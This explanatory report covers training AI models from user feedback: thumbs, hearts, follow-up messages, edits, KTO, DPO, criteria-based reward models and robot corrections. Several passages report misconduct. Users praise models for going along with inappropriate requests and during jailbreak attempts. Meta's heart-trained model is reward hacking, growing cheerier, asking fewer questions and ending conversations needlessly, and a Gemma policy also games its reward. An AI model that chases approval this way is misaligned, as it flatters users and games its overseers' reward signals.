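Systems can record behaviour from nearly every user, including those who never click thumbs up or down, but it is harder to interpret. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, studied AI overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above their results. In ordinary search, a user who opens a page and stays for more than 30 seconds has probably found it useful. Below an AI overview, the same visit could mean the summary left the question unanswered or made the user curious about something else.

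The study collected 6,589 search records from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine, who had rated the overview from 1 to 5 in a pop-up questionnaire. Its method has a language model interpret each action in context, then predict the rating. After training, the model's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.46, compared with 0.29 for a simple rule based on reading time. The model's predictions therefore account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

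Behavioural data added information that the text lacked. An untrained version of the method scored 0.41 with all the information and 0.35 without the behavioural data. But all the ratings came from people who answered the questionnaire, so the model may be less accurate for people who ignore such requests.

### Feedback in the next message

Chatbot users often say what they think of an answer in their next message. After reading the supplier email, a user might write "That's the wrong order number", which points out an error, or "The order number is 4471", which also supplies the fix. They might instead rephrase the request, ask for missing information or say thanks. A language model can read the conversation and sort messages into these five categories.

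*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) extracted more than 170,000 pieces of feedback this way and reported that training on them was useful. *WildFeedback* (2024) turned similar messages into preference data and reported that models trained on it matched users' preferences better.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, were less optimistic. They labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of the later ones. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

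Praise was rare, and the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. Liu and colleagues read these conversations and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with inappropriate requests. Some used praise as encouragement while trying to *jailbreak* the model (get past its safety training). Rewarding every praised answer would reinforce this compliance.

The researchers therefore focused on complaints. They had a stronger model rewrite the answers users had complained about, taking the complaints into account, and then trained on the new answers. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions, but not on WildBench, whose questions are longer and more complex.

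Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* that the usual evaluations underrate this feedback. They had a larger and a smaller model revise faulty answers with and without the user's complaint. On real conversations, the larger model fixed 70% of the problems without the complaint and 89% with it, while the smaller model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. They then asked another language model to pick the better revision in cases where only the one made with the complaint had fixed the problem. It picked that revision just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

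This doesn't settle the disagreement, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested revisions of individual answers, while Liu and colleagues' mixed results came from training. A language model also judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with human checks on real conversations. Agreement was much better on artificial errors, and complaints still helped there.

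Their data also shows why a useful complaint can make a poor training example. A filtering model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback should apply to everyone asking the same question. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan. The request helps with this user's recipe, but a model trained on it without the context might start giving vegan recipes to everyone.

### Letting the system choose what to ask

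A product can use *adaptive querying* to choose which kind of feedback to request each time, based on how informative an answer would probably be, how much effort it would take and how likely the person is to give one. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) presents a version for robots learning to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on the way to a goal.

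The robot groups similar situations and asks more questions in groups where recent feedback contradicted its predictions. It then gives each feedback format a score:

score = ψ / (V · C) + √(log t / (n + ε))

Here ψ is the probability that the person answers in that format, and C is the effort it takes. V measures how much the robot's predictions still differed from the feedback after it last learned from that format. Anand and Saisubramanian call V the information gain, but the formula divides by it, so a smaller V gives a higher score. The square root is a bonus for formats the robot has rarely tried. In it, t is the current round, n is the number of times the robot has received that format, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

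In an example with invented numbers, an assistant's users give a thumb 80% of the time, at an effort of 1, and an edit 30% of the time, at an effort of 4. If V is 0.5 for thumbs and 0.1 for edits, the first part of the score is 1.6 for thumbs and 0.75 for edits. In round 11, after nine thumbs and one edit, the bonus is about 0.52 for thumbs and 1.55 for edits. The totals are 2.12 for thumbs and 2.30 for edits, so the assistant asks for an edit.

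In four simulated environments, this method avoided side effects at least as well as the alternatives. Corrections worked well with little feedback. Approvals needed much more, but worked considerably better when combined with corrections. The researchers did not test the method with live users. They assumed all feedback was accurate and gave the robot ψ and C in advance. They also kept ψ constant, although users who see too many requests may stop answering.

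### What to record

A developer who saves only the thumb can't later work out what the user was judging or what else they could have done. A record of one piece of feedback on the supplier email could contain these fields:

| Field | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The request, earlier messages and attached order | Treating a personal request, such as a vegan recipe, as a rule for everyone |
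| Output | The exact draft before any edits | Crediting the model with the user's words |
| Model version | The version that wrote the draft | Mistaking feedback on an old model for on-policy data |
| Probability of the output | The probability that this version gave the draft | Giving too much weight to drafts the old version wrote more often |
| Whether the user saw it | On screen for 12 seconds, all at once | Counting an unseen draft as one the user ignored |
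| Options offered | Thumbs, "can't tell", edit and cancel | Taking the absence of dislikes as approval when there was no dislike button |
| Signal | Cancelled, with no edit | Combining stops, abstentions and silence into a single "no" |
| Delay | 9 seconds after the draft appeared | Treating a late response as no response, or a first reaction as a lasting judgement |

Recording the probability with which the model wrote each draft lets the developer correct for later changes in the model. If the old version wrote a draft with probability 0.4 and the current one would write it with probability 0.2, the draft appears in the log twice as often as the current model would write it. The developer can compensate by giving each copy half the weight. It's best to save the probability when the model writes the draft, because calculating it later requires the same model and settings that produced it.

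It also helps to record how an answer was displayed. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that users judged the same answers more harshly when they appeared all at once than when they appeared gradually. Without that record, a developer could mistake this effect for a difference in quality.

If the system chooses when to ask for feedback, the record should also include each request and the probability of making it, because adaptive querying oversamples some situations by design.

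Users may not expect the product to keep all of this. Many of the eBay participants assumed that a dislike would include the AI's answer and the interaction leading up to it, but only two of the 13 mentioned that it might include other data, such as their location or purchase history. Most of the products that Frik and colleagues examined did not indicate what they would send with the feedback or how the company would use it.

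## Training on likes and dislikes

A developer can train on a log of likes and dislikes in two ways. It can fit a classifier that predicts whether users will like or dislike an answer, then train the policy to score well under that classifier, much as the standard method uses a reward model. Or it can train the policy directly on the logged answers, making the liked ones more probable and the disliked ones less so.

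### Predicting the reaction

The classifier reads the conversation and the answer and produces a number, s, which σ turns into the probability of a like, p = σ(s). The loss for each logged answer, called binary cross-entropy, is

−log p if the user liked it, and −log(1 − p) if not

If the classifier gives the supplier email a 10% chance of a like, the loss is 2.3 when the user likes it and 0.1 when the user doesn't. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same form, but it applies σ to the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so anything the prompt adds to both scores cancels out. A classifier trained on single answers has no second score to subtract, so it also learns which requests tend to get likes.

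Han and colleagues found that the classifier was about 3% less accurate than the Bradley–Terry model at picking the preferred answer. A classifier trained on real clicks would probably be less accurate still, because some users are more likely to click than others. The test didn't capture those differences, since its annotators had to judge every pair.

When many people see the same answer, a developer can calculate a reward from counts instead of predicting it. Li, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards AI Search Paradigm*, describe a formula for Baidu's search engine:

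(likes − dislikes) / (page views + clicks)

With raw counts of 30 likes, 10 dislikes, 900 views and 100 clicks, the reward would be 0.02, though Baidu first puts the counts on a logarithmic scale and groups them into equal intervals. Li and colleagues call page views a positive sign, yet in this formula more views reduce the reward of a well-liked answer. The formula is also of little use for an email draft that only one person will read.

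### Meta's heart reactions

Han and colleagues at Meta give the most detailed public account of a classifier trained on real reactions. They wanted a signal that users gave often enough, that correlated with long-term satisfaction, and that was clearly positive or negative. They tested how hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down were associated with whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, controlling for how much each person used the assistant on that first day. Hearts had the strongest positive association, and thumbs down had a negative one. This doesn't show that pleasing users makes them return, since people who already enjoy chatting with an assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

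Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart, so ordinary traffic would give a classifier almost no positive examples. The researchers therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10% had hearts. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns, the latest prompt, the response, and a label. The label was 1 if the response received a heart and 0 if it didn't, whatever the user's reason for not giving one.

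In a test on 5,000 later conversations, the classifier scored a message with a heart higher than one without 85% of the time. Its scores correlated only weakly with length (0.10), which matters because a policy can easily exploit a preference for long answers.

The classifier had mainly learned to recognise a tone. Users tended to give hearts to encouraging messages, cheerful goodbyes, and factual answers they believed were correct, but the classifier was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to some valid refusals, because users seldom give hearts to refusals. The researchers tried filtering out such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only slightly, so they kept the data and used a separate safety reward to counteract the bias.

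The classifier predicted users' reactions well. The researchers used it to score the answers of ten versions of the chat model to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared each version's average score with the change in how often real users gave hearts when they tried it. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but a standard 95% confidence interval still runs from about 0.80 to 0.99. Meta had not trained any of the ten to earn hearts, so the result shows that the score predicts reactions to ordinary models, but it can't show whether the score still does so once a model is trained to raise it.

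### Correcting for the extra hearts

Raising hearts from 0.1% to 10% of the training data also raises every probability that the classifier gives. To produce that mix from ordinary traffic, a developer could keep every message with a heart and one in 111 of the others. This multiplies the odds of a heart by 111, so recovering the true odds means dividing by 111:

true odds = p / (1 − p) × (0.001 / 0.999) / (0.1 / 0.9) = p / (1 − p) / 111

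A score of 0.5 means odds of 1 to 1. Dividing by 111 gives odds of 1 to 111, or a probability of about 0.9%. The same division turns a score of 0.1 into a probability of 0.1%, the average rate.

The correction never changes which of two answers has the higher score, so a developer who samples four answers and keeps the one most likely to get a heart will keep the same one with or without the correction.

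The correction matters when the developer adds the probability to another reward. Suppose draft A has a heart score of 0.5 and draft B has 0.1, but B is ahead by 0.05 on helpfulness. If hearts have a weight of 0.3, A's uncorrected lead on hearts is 0.12, so A has the higher total reward. After the correction, that lead is only 0.0024, so B has the higher total. A weight chosen for one scale is therefore wrong for the other. Using s instead of p avoids this problem because the correction lowers every s by the same amount, about 4.7.

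Forecasts need the correction too. Meta's unmodified model had an average heart score of 0.0221 on the fixed prompts. If that score were a true probability, users would give about 22,000 hearts per million messages, but the live figure was about 1,000. Uncorrected scores are safer for estimating relative changes, at least when the scores are this low.

### What happened when Meta trained on the score

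Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in all three versions, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. Each reward had its own set of prompts. At each step the model wrote four answers, and the training used the best one, with a KL penalty. The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

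| Weight on hearts | Change in live heart rate | Average helpfulness score | Safety violations | False refusals | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Users left about 1,000 hearts per million messages with the unmodified model, 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The 95% confidence interval is 0.7% to 18.7% for the 9.7% increase and 18.7% to 37.4% for the 28% increase. These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every prompt as independent. Meta assigned users rather than prompts to each model, and someone who likes leaving hearts may leave several. With wider intervals, the 28% increase would probably still be distinguishable from zero, but the 9.7% increase might not be.

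The average heart score had risen by 18% and 33%, in both cases slightly more than the live rate did, but within the margins of error. So the classifier still predicted hearts reasonably well, even for models trained on it.

It was a worse guide to quality. The researchers report that helpfulness fell by 4% with the lower weight and 16% with the higher one. These percentages are hard to interpret because they compare scores from a Bradley–Terry model, whose zero point is arbitrary. The drops in points, 0.07 and 0.25 respectively, are more meaningful. If every answer had become worse by 0.07 points, the helpfulness model would predict that people prefer the original answer 52% of the time. With a drop of 0.25 points, it would predict 56%.

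The changes were most visible in how the model talked. It became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The rate of heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also started ending conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it said goodbye each time.

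This happens because people often leave a heart as they finish a conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The probability of a heart is the probability that the user is pleased multiplied by the probability that a pleased user clicks. A goodbye can raise the second probability without raising the first, and the classifier can't separate the two because it learned only from clicks. Han and colleagues limited this reward hacking by choosing a lower weight. They suggest that a developer could instead reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, since a helpfulness model should give a goodbye a high score at the end of a conversation but not in the middle.

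### Training the policy directly

A developer who doesn't want to train a classifier can use the likes and dislikes on the policy itself. The usual way to do this builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 for preference pairs. DPO starts from the standard method's trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. The policy with the best possible trade-off gives each answer the probability

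π(y | x) = π_start(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all the answers add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ · ρ(y) + λ · log Z(x), with ρ(y) = log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

The *log-ratio*, ρ, measures how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The equation means that a policy already contains a reward for each answer, so there is no need for a separate reward model. Z(x) is impractical to calculate because it depends on every possible answer, but it's the same for two answers to the same prompt. Putting both rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula makes it cancel, which leaves the DPO loss:

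−log σ(λ · ρ_chosen − λ · ρ_rejected)

A single liked draft has no partner to cancel Z(x). Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced the partner with a *reference point*, z₀. Their method takes its name, Kahneman–Tversky optimization, from the psychologists whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly. The KTO loss is

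liked: w_like · [1 − σ(λ · (ρ − z₀))]

disliked: w_dislike · [1 − σ(λ · (z₀ − ρ))]

The loss for a liked draft falls as the draft's log-ratio rises above the reference point, and the loss for a disliked draft falls as its log-ratio drops below that point. The weights w_like and w_dislike set how much each type of feedback counts. Ethayarajh and colleagues write β where this report writes λ, and use λ for the weights. Prospect theory's curve for how people value gains and losses made training numerically unstable, so they used σ instead.

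The reference point is the average log-ratio of the answers that the current policy would give, which is the KL divergence from the starting model. If the policy makes a liked draft more probable through a crude change that affects everything it writes, the reference point rises too, and the draft's log-ratio doesn't improve relative to it. To improve, the policy has to learn what is specific to the liked draft. Sampling new answers to calculate the average would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it from mismatched prompts and answers in each training batch, such as a birthday poem as a reply to the supplier request. They average the log-ratios of these pairs and replace a negative result with zero. They acknowledge that the estimate is biased, but it requires little computation.

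KTO's formula for a liked draft closely resembles the earlier one for the probability of approval, σ(β · (r − τ)), but its threshold depends on the policy, whereas τ was specific to the user. A thumbs-up from someone who approves of everything therefore counts as much as one from someone who almost never clicks.

### One liked and one disliked draft

Suppose λ is 0.1 (the default Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend), both weights are 1, and the reference point is 4. A user liked a 150-word draft, and each word is now about 10% more probable than at the start of training. The words' log-ratios add up to about 14, which is 10 above the reference point, so the loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × 10), or 0.27.

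Another user disliked a different draft, whose log-ratio is 9, or 5 above the reference point. The policy has also made this draft more probable. The loss is 1 − σ(0.1 × −5), or 0.62. Training will raise the liked draft's probability and lower the disliked draft's.

The strength of each push is w · λ · σ · (1 − σ), which is greatest when a draft is at the reference point. The liked draft gets 79% of the maximum push and the disliked draft 94%. A liked draft that was 50 below the reference point would get less than 3%, so such drafts have little effect on KTO training. The rationale is that a like for a draft so improbable under the policy may be a mistake. This protects the policy from accidental clicks, but it can also prevent it from learning something new and difficult.

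If the two drafts had been answers to the same prompt, DPO could have used them as a pair. Its loss would be −log σ(0.1 × (14 − 9)), or 0.47. The loss depends only on the difference between 14 and 9, so it stays the same if both drafts become less probable by the same factor. DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the policy gets most wrong, which makes it more sensitive to mislabelled data.

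The weights can compensate for having many more labels of one type. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing them so that

(w_like × number of likes) / (w_dislike × number of dislikes)

is between 1 and 1.5. With one like for every ten dislikes, w_dislike could stay at 1 and w_like would be between 10 and 15. They found this range by experiment and suggest going below 1 when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxic language. Changing the weights balances the labels that the developer has, but it doesn't correct for the users who never clicked.

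### How KTO compares with DPO

To compare the methods on the same data, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into two separate answers, labelling the preferred one as liked and the other as disliked. The table shows results for Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), difficult reasoning (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

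| Training | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the supervised model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
| KTO with one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 | 58.5 | 30.7 |

KTO scored 13.5 points higher than DPO in mathematics and 8.5 points higher in reasoning, but the two differed by less than one point in general knowledge and programming. KTO kept most of its lead when trained on only one answer from each pair. Removing the reference point lowered its scores in mathematics and reasoning by about four points each.

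The advantage was less consistent when GPT-4 judged the answers of other models. Among Llama models trained without the supervised step, KTO did significantly better than DPO at 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly among the Pythia models, which had up to 12 billion parameters.

KTO also worked with very few likes. When the researchers discarded 90% of the liked answers and raised w_like to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on all the data. They also tried an even simpler method, giving every preferred answer a reward of +1 and every rejected one a reward of −1, and using these rewards in a simplified reinforcement learning step. This matched DPO for every model except the largest, although it was sensitive to its settings.

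Discarding the pairing may help with noisy data, since KTO puts less weight on answers whose labels look wrong. It may also help when people disagree. Suppose 60% of people prefer draft A, 40% prefer draft B, and the starting model is much more likely to produce B. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the best policy under DPO can still be more likely to produce B. With λ at 0.1, this happens if the starting model was more than about 58 times as likely to produce B as A. KTO, with equal weights, moves the policy towards A. They also point out that many theories of fairness reject always siding with the majority.

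The KTO paper recommends its method for data that is already binary, particularly when one label is much more common, and DPO for preference pairs with little noise or contradiction. The recommendation for binary data is reasonable, since DPO can't use ratings of single answers. But the experiments don't show how KTO performs on clicks from a product, because their labels came from preference pairs and they removed 90% of the likes at random. In a real log, likes are not missing at random, as the cheerful goodbyes in Meta's data show.

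*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the method to models that refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it word by word. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual.

### Learning from dislikes alone

Some products mostly collect complaints, so a developer might have plenty of dislikes and hardly any likes. Training only on dislikes can ruin the policy, while training only on likes is fairly safe because it means imitating answers people approved of.

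Suppose the starting model writes a polite draft 50% of the time, a blunt one 30% of the time and a rambling one 20% of the time, and users dislike only the blunt one. A simple loss would train the policy to lower log π(blunt). Cutting the probability from 30% to 3% lowers the loss by 2.3, and so does every further tenfold cut, so the loss has no lower bound. The loss also doesn't specify where the probability should go, so the policy could lower it just as well by writing gibberish as by writing the polite draft.

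Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, a Google DeepMind paper, showed how to prevent this. Their method maximises

α · (average of log π over liked answers) − (1 − α) · (average of log π over disliked answers) − λ · KL(π_start, π)

Setting α to 1 uses only likes, setting it to 0 uses only dislikes, and anything in between uses both. The answers don't have to come in pairs. The KL term here averages over answers from the starting model, so it penalises the policy for making those answers less likely.

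The researchers derived this term instead of adding it as a precaution. In their framework, the ideal policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by the chance that the answer is good, and rescales the results. The chance that an answer is good is 1 minus the chance that it is bad. Rewriting the objective in terms of bad answers produces two parts, one that lowers the probability of bad answers and one that holds everything else in place.

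For the three drafts, using only dislikes, the best policy gives each draft a probability proportional to

λ · π_start(draft) − (share of the dislikes that the draft received)

With λ at 5, the values are 2.5, 0.5 and 1, so the policy writes the polite draft 62.5% of the time, the blunt one 12.5% and the rambling one 25%. With λ at 3.33, the blunt draft's probability falls to zero and the other two keep their original proportions, at 71% and 29%. With λ below 3.33, the value for the blunt draft is negative, which means the KL term is too weak to stop its log-probability from falling forever.

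Abdolmaleki and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk. Policies that learned only from bad actions needed λ above about 1, and could quickly collapse without the KL term. Policies that learned only from good actions worked at every value tested, including 0. Policies that learned from both needed λ above 0.5 for the best results.

Dislikes can be very useful when the KL term limits their effect. In one experiment, a robot arm learned to stack objects from 140,000 recorded attempts, many of them bad. Imitating all of them gave an average reward of 24. Adding a term for the good actions in the first 40,000 attempts raised this only to 26, while adding a term for the bad ones raised it to 77. Using both gave 93. The researchers set up the data to make this effect strong, and say it may be weaker in more natural settings.

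They also trained Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt. The top two counted as good and the bottom two as bad. The policy learned faster from both labels than from either alone, and did about as well as with DPO. With both labels, it was also the quickest to start reward hacking. Its reward kept rising after its answers had started to get worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

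KTO deals with endless pushing differently. Its loss levels off, so a disliked answer already far below the reference point gets almost no further push. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested it with up to ten dislikes per like.

### Splitting approval into named criteria

All these methods treat a like or dislike as a rating of the whole answer. If a user dislikes the supplier email because the order number is wrong, training will also make its polite tone less probable. With enough data, other people's likes for polite drafts may correct this, but knowing the reason for the dislike would be more efficient.

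In *RLBFF*, a paper from NVIDIA, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) break approval into yes-or-no answers to specific criteria, which they call binary flexible feedback. The supplier email might get "yes" for clarity, "yes" for politeness and "no" for accuracy. They chose yes or no over a five-point scale because people disagree about what a 3 or a 4 means, and the line between concise and very concise is even harder to draw.

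The researchers got the criteria from about 40,000 prompts, each with two answers. Up to three annotators had written a paragraph of feedback on each answer. A language model extracted each criterion from the feedback, quoted the supporting words, and marked the criterion as met, unmet or partly met. The researchers dropped the partly met ones, about 14%, and any that the other annotators hadn't raised in similar words. That left around 100,000 of about 1.2 million extracted criteria, or 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning. In a check of 126 examples, the majority view of three volunteers matched the extracted criterion 89% of the time.

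The reward model reads a prompt, an answer and one criterion, then predicts "yes" or "no". The reward is log P(yes) − log P(no). The same answer can therefore get a high reward for clarity and a low one for accuracy, and the developer can choose which criterion to use without retraining the reward model.

The researchers compared this model with two others trained on similar data. One was a Bradley–Terry model trained on preference pairs, and the other predicted only whether annotators found an answer helpful. The helpfulness model is the closest of the three to a classifier trained on likes. Scores are percentages on two tests of whether a reward model picks the better answer.

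| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, from pairs | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| One yes-or-no label for helpfulness | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Named criteria | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| Named criteria, always asked about accuracy | 81.9 | 70.9 |

A single yes-or-no label did slightly better than pairs, which agrees with the KTO results. Named criteria did better still, but part of this improvement came from telling the model which criterion suited each part of the test. When the researchers always asked about accuracy, the model's advantage over the helpfulness label disappeared on JudgeBench and fell to two points on RM-Bench. A developer who doesn't know what a user cares about would have to guess the criterion.

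Wang and colleagues also used named criteria to train Qwen3-32B, an open model. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6, compared with 47.5 after training with the Bradley–Terry model. The comparison gives the named criteria an advantage, because their reward model generated lengthy reasoning before each verdict, while the Bradley–Terry model gave a score immediately.

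A product would struggle to collect feedback this detailed. The annotators wrote between 50 and 250 words about each answer, and colleagues' comments could confirm what they wrote, while most users leave at most a thumbs up or down. A developer could let users add a reason to their rating and train on any criterion they name. When a user gives no reason for disliking a draft, a language model could guess one, but the developer would then be training on the model's guess instead of the user's judgement.

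## Training on corrections, takeovers and stops

A user who rewrites a sentence in the supplier email shows the developer what they would rather have and that they found the draft worth interrupting. The new sentence is the content of the override, and stepping in is the act. A correction includes both, while a stop includes only the act. Training methods differ in which of these they use. This matters because people can often tell that something is going wrong without knowing how best to fix it.

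### Three uses for one edited email

Suppose the assistant writes a draft and the user changes one sentence from "We demand an explanation" to "Could you tell us what happened?" Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) that an edit like this contains three kinds of training data that researchers usually study separately.

The simplest option is to use the edited email, y′, as a *supervised target*. The policy learns to imitate it, just as it would imitate an answer written by a contractor, with the loss

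−log π(y′ | x)

If the policy gives the new sentence a 2% probability at that point in the email, the sentence adds 3.9 to the loss. The 56 words that the user didn't change also add to the loss, so the policy learns to repeat sentences that the user left alone, including any that weren't worth the effort of changing.

The developer can instead treat the edit as a preference pair, with the edited email preferred to the original, and train on it with DPO. A language model writes from left to right, so the words before the edit have the same probability in both versions and cancel out of the loss, leaving only the changed sentence and the text after it. This approach assumes only that the edited email is better than the draft, even if it still isn't good, so it suits users who stop editing halfway. However, if the user accepts a draft unchanged, the two texts are identical. The DPO loss is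 then always 0.69, and the policy learns nothing from the pair.

The third kind of data is the amount of editing the user did. Misra and colleagues measure it with the *Levenshtein distance*, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The user replaced four words and added two, so the distance in words is 6. Dividing by the length of the draft gives 0.1. The developer can fit a model that predicts the amount of editing, then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to train the policy to write drafts that are predicted to need little editing.

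An unchanged draft has a cost of zero, so this approach does learn from drafts that users accept. But the cost measures only the user's work, not how serious the error was. Correcting the order number changes one word and has a cost of 0.017, a sixth of the cost of softening the tone, although a wrong order number could do far more harm.

### Which use works best

Misra and colleagues assumed that users tend to edit towards better drafts, and worked out when each approach should succeed. In their model, if the best policy would write draft B four times as often as draft A, users turn A into B four times as often as B into A. Pairs of edited and original drafts then follow the Bradley–Terry formula, which justifies using DPO.

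They also assume that users have some minimum probability of turning any draft into the best possible one. If that probability is 20%, a round of edits closes at least 20% of the gap between the starting model and the best policy. A policy that imitates the edited drafts may still have 80% of the gap left, however much data the developer collects. DPO avoids this limit but needs logs that cover enough different drafts. Learning from the cost works best when the cost is easy to predict and the starting model already writes good drafts fairly often.

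The researchers tested the first two approaches with a language model simulating the user. Its preferences varied by kind of document, such as bullet points for one and a question-and-answer format for another. In half of the training sets, the simulated user edited each draft to satisfy every relevant preference, while in the other half it addressed only some of them. Each trained policy then wrote 200 new summaries or emails for a user who enforced every preference. The table shows the average edit cost, where lower is better.

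| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating edited texts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on edited and original texts | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between trained policies | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

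Imitation barely improved summaries when the training edits were partial, as the theory predicts. DPO did better with partial edits, but with full edits it made the summaries worse than no training did. This may be partly because policies trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring the cost.

Adding the two losses produced by far the best summaries but barely improved emails after partial edits. The method in the last row keeps several trained policies and learns during use which one leads to the fewest edits. It never came first or did very badly. Its largest gap from the best method was 0.159, almost the same as the 0.161 for the combined loss.

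Misra and colleagues analysed learning from the cost in theory only, because their version was hard to implement. They also left a study with real users to future work. Their simulated users always edited towards a fixed list of preferences, but a real user may edit because the facts have changed or a colleague has asked for different wording.

### Putting the preference into words

A developer can also learn from edits without changing the model. Fine-tuning a separate model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate earlier safety testing. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) therefore kept the model fixed and changed its instructions.

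After each substantial edit, the method prompts a language model to describe a preference that would explain the change, such as "informal, with no closing". It stores the description with a numerical representation of the request. When a new request arrives, the method finds the most similar earlier ones, combines their descriptions, and adds the result to the prompt. The user can read the description and correct it.

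Gao and colleagues tested the method on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the user. The best versions reduced total editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. Keeping different kinds of document apart was important, because methods that inferred a single preference for all of them led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all.

Fewer edits didn't always mean that the method had correctly inferred the user's preferences. The version with the fewest email edits produced a description closest to the right kind of email only 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a small check, three human users edited 20 summaries to match preferences that the researchers gave them. The total edit distance averaged 211 for the method's summaries and 98 for summaries written with the true preference in the prompt.

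### Why robots need more than perfect demonstrations

A robot's mistakes can build on each other, whereas a mistake in one email draft doesn't affect the next. *Behavioural cloning*, the simplest way to train a robot from human examples, records a person doing the task and trains the policy to copy the person's action in each situation. If the person does the task perfectly, the recordings contain no examples of recovering from a mistake. A small error then takes the robot into a situation the person never faced, where it's more likely to make another.

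Suppose a robot makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 in familiar situations, but after its first mistake it gets every later step wrong. On average, it would make 4.9 mistakes in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length almost quadruples the mistakes. If it recovered immediately after each mistake, it would average 0.1 mistakes in the shorter task and 0.2 in the longer one.

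*DAgger*, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, fixes this by collecting examples in the situations the robot gets into. The robot attempts the task, and an expert then labels every situation it encountered with the right action. The developer adds these labels to the existing data, retrains the policy and repeats the process. The number of errors then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of the square of its length.

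Labelling every situation is tedious, and experts find it hard to give good labels when they aren't in control. *HG-DAgger*, a human-gated version of DAgger by Kelly and colleagues, lets the expert watch and take over whenever they choose. The policy learns only from the expert's actions during these takeovers. This data is easier to collect, but its quality depends on how well the expert acts.

The same problem could affect an assistant working through a long task. If it has seen only perfect examples, it may not know what to do after opening the wrong file or misreading an order.

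### Corrections in π∗0.6

The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections with reinforcement learning to train π∗0.6, a model that turns camera images and instructions in everyday language into robot movements. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso.

The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then practised particular tasks on real robots. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and during some attempts an expert took over by remote control to correct mistakes. A second model learned to predict how many more steps the robot would need to succeed, with a large penalty for failure. The researchers used these predictions to estimate the *advantage* of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected.

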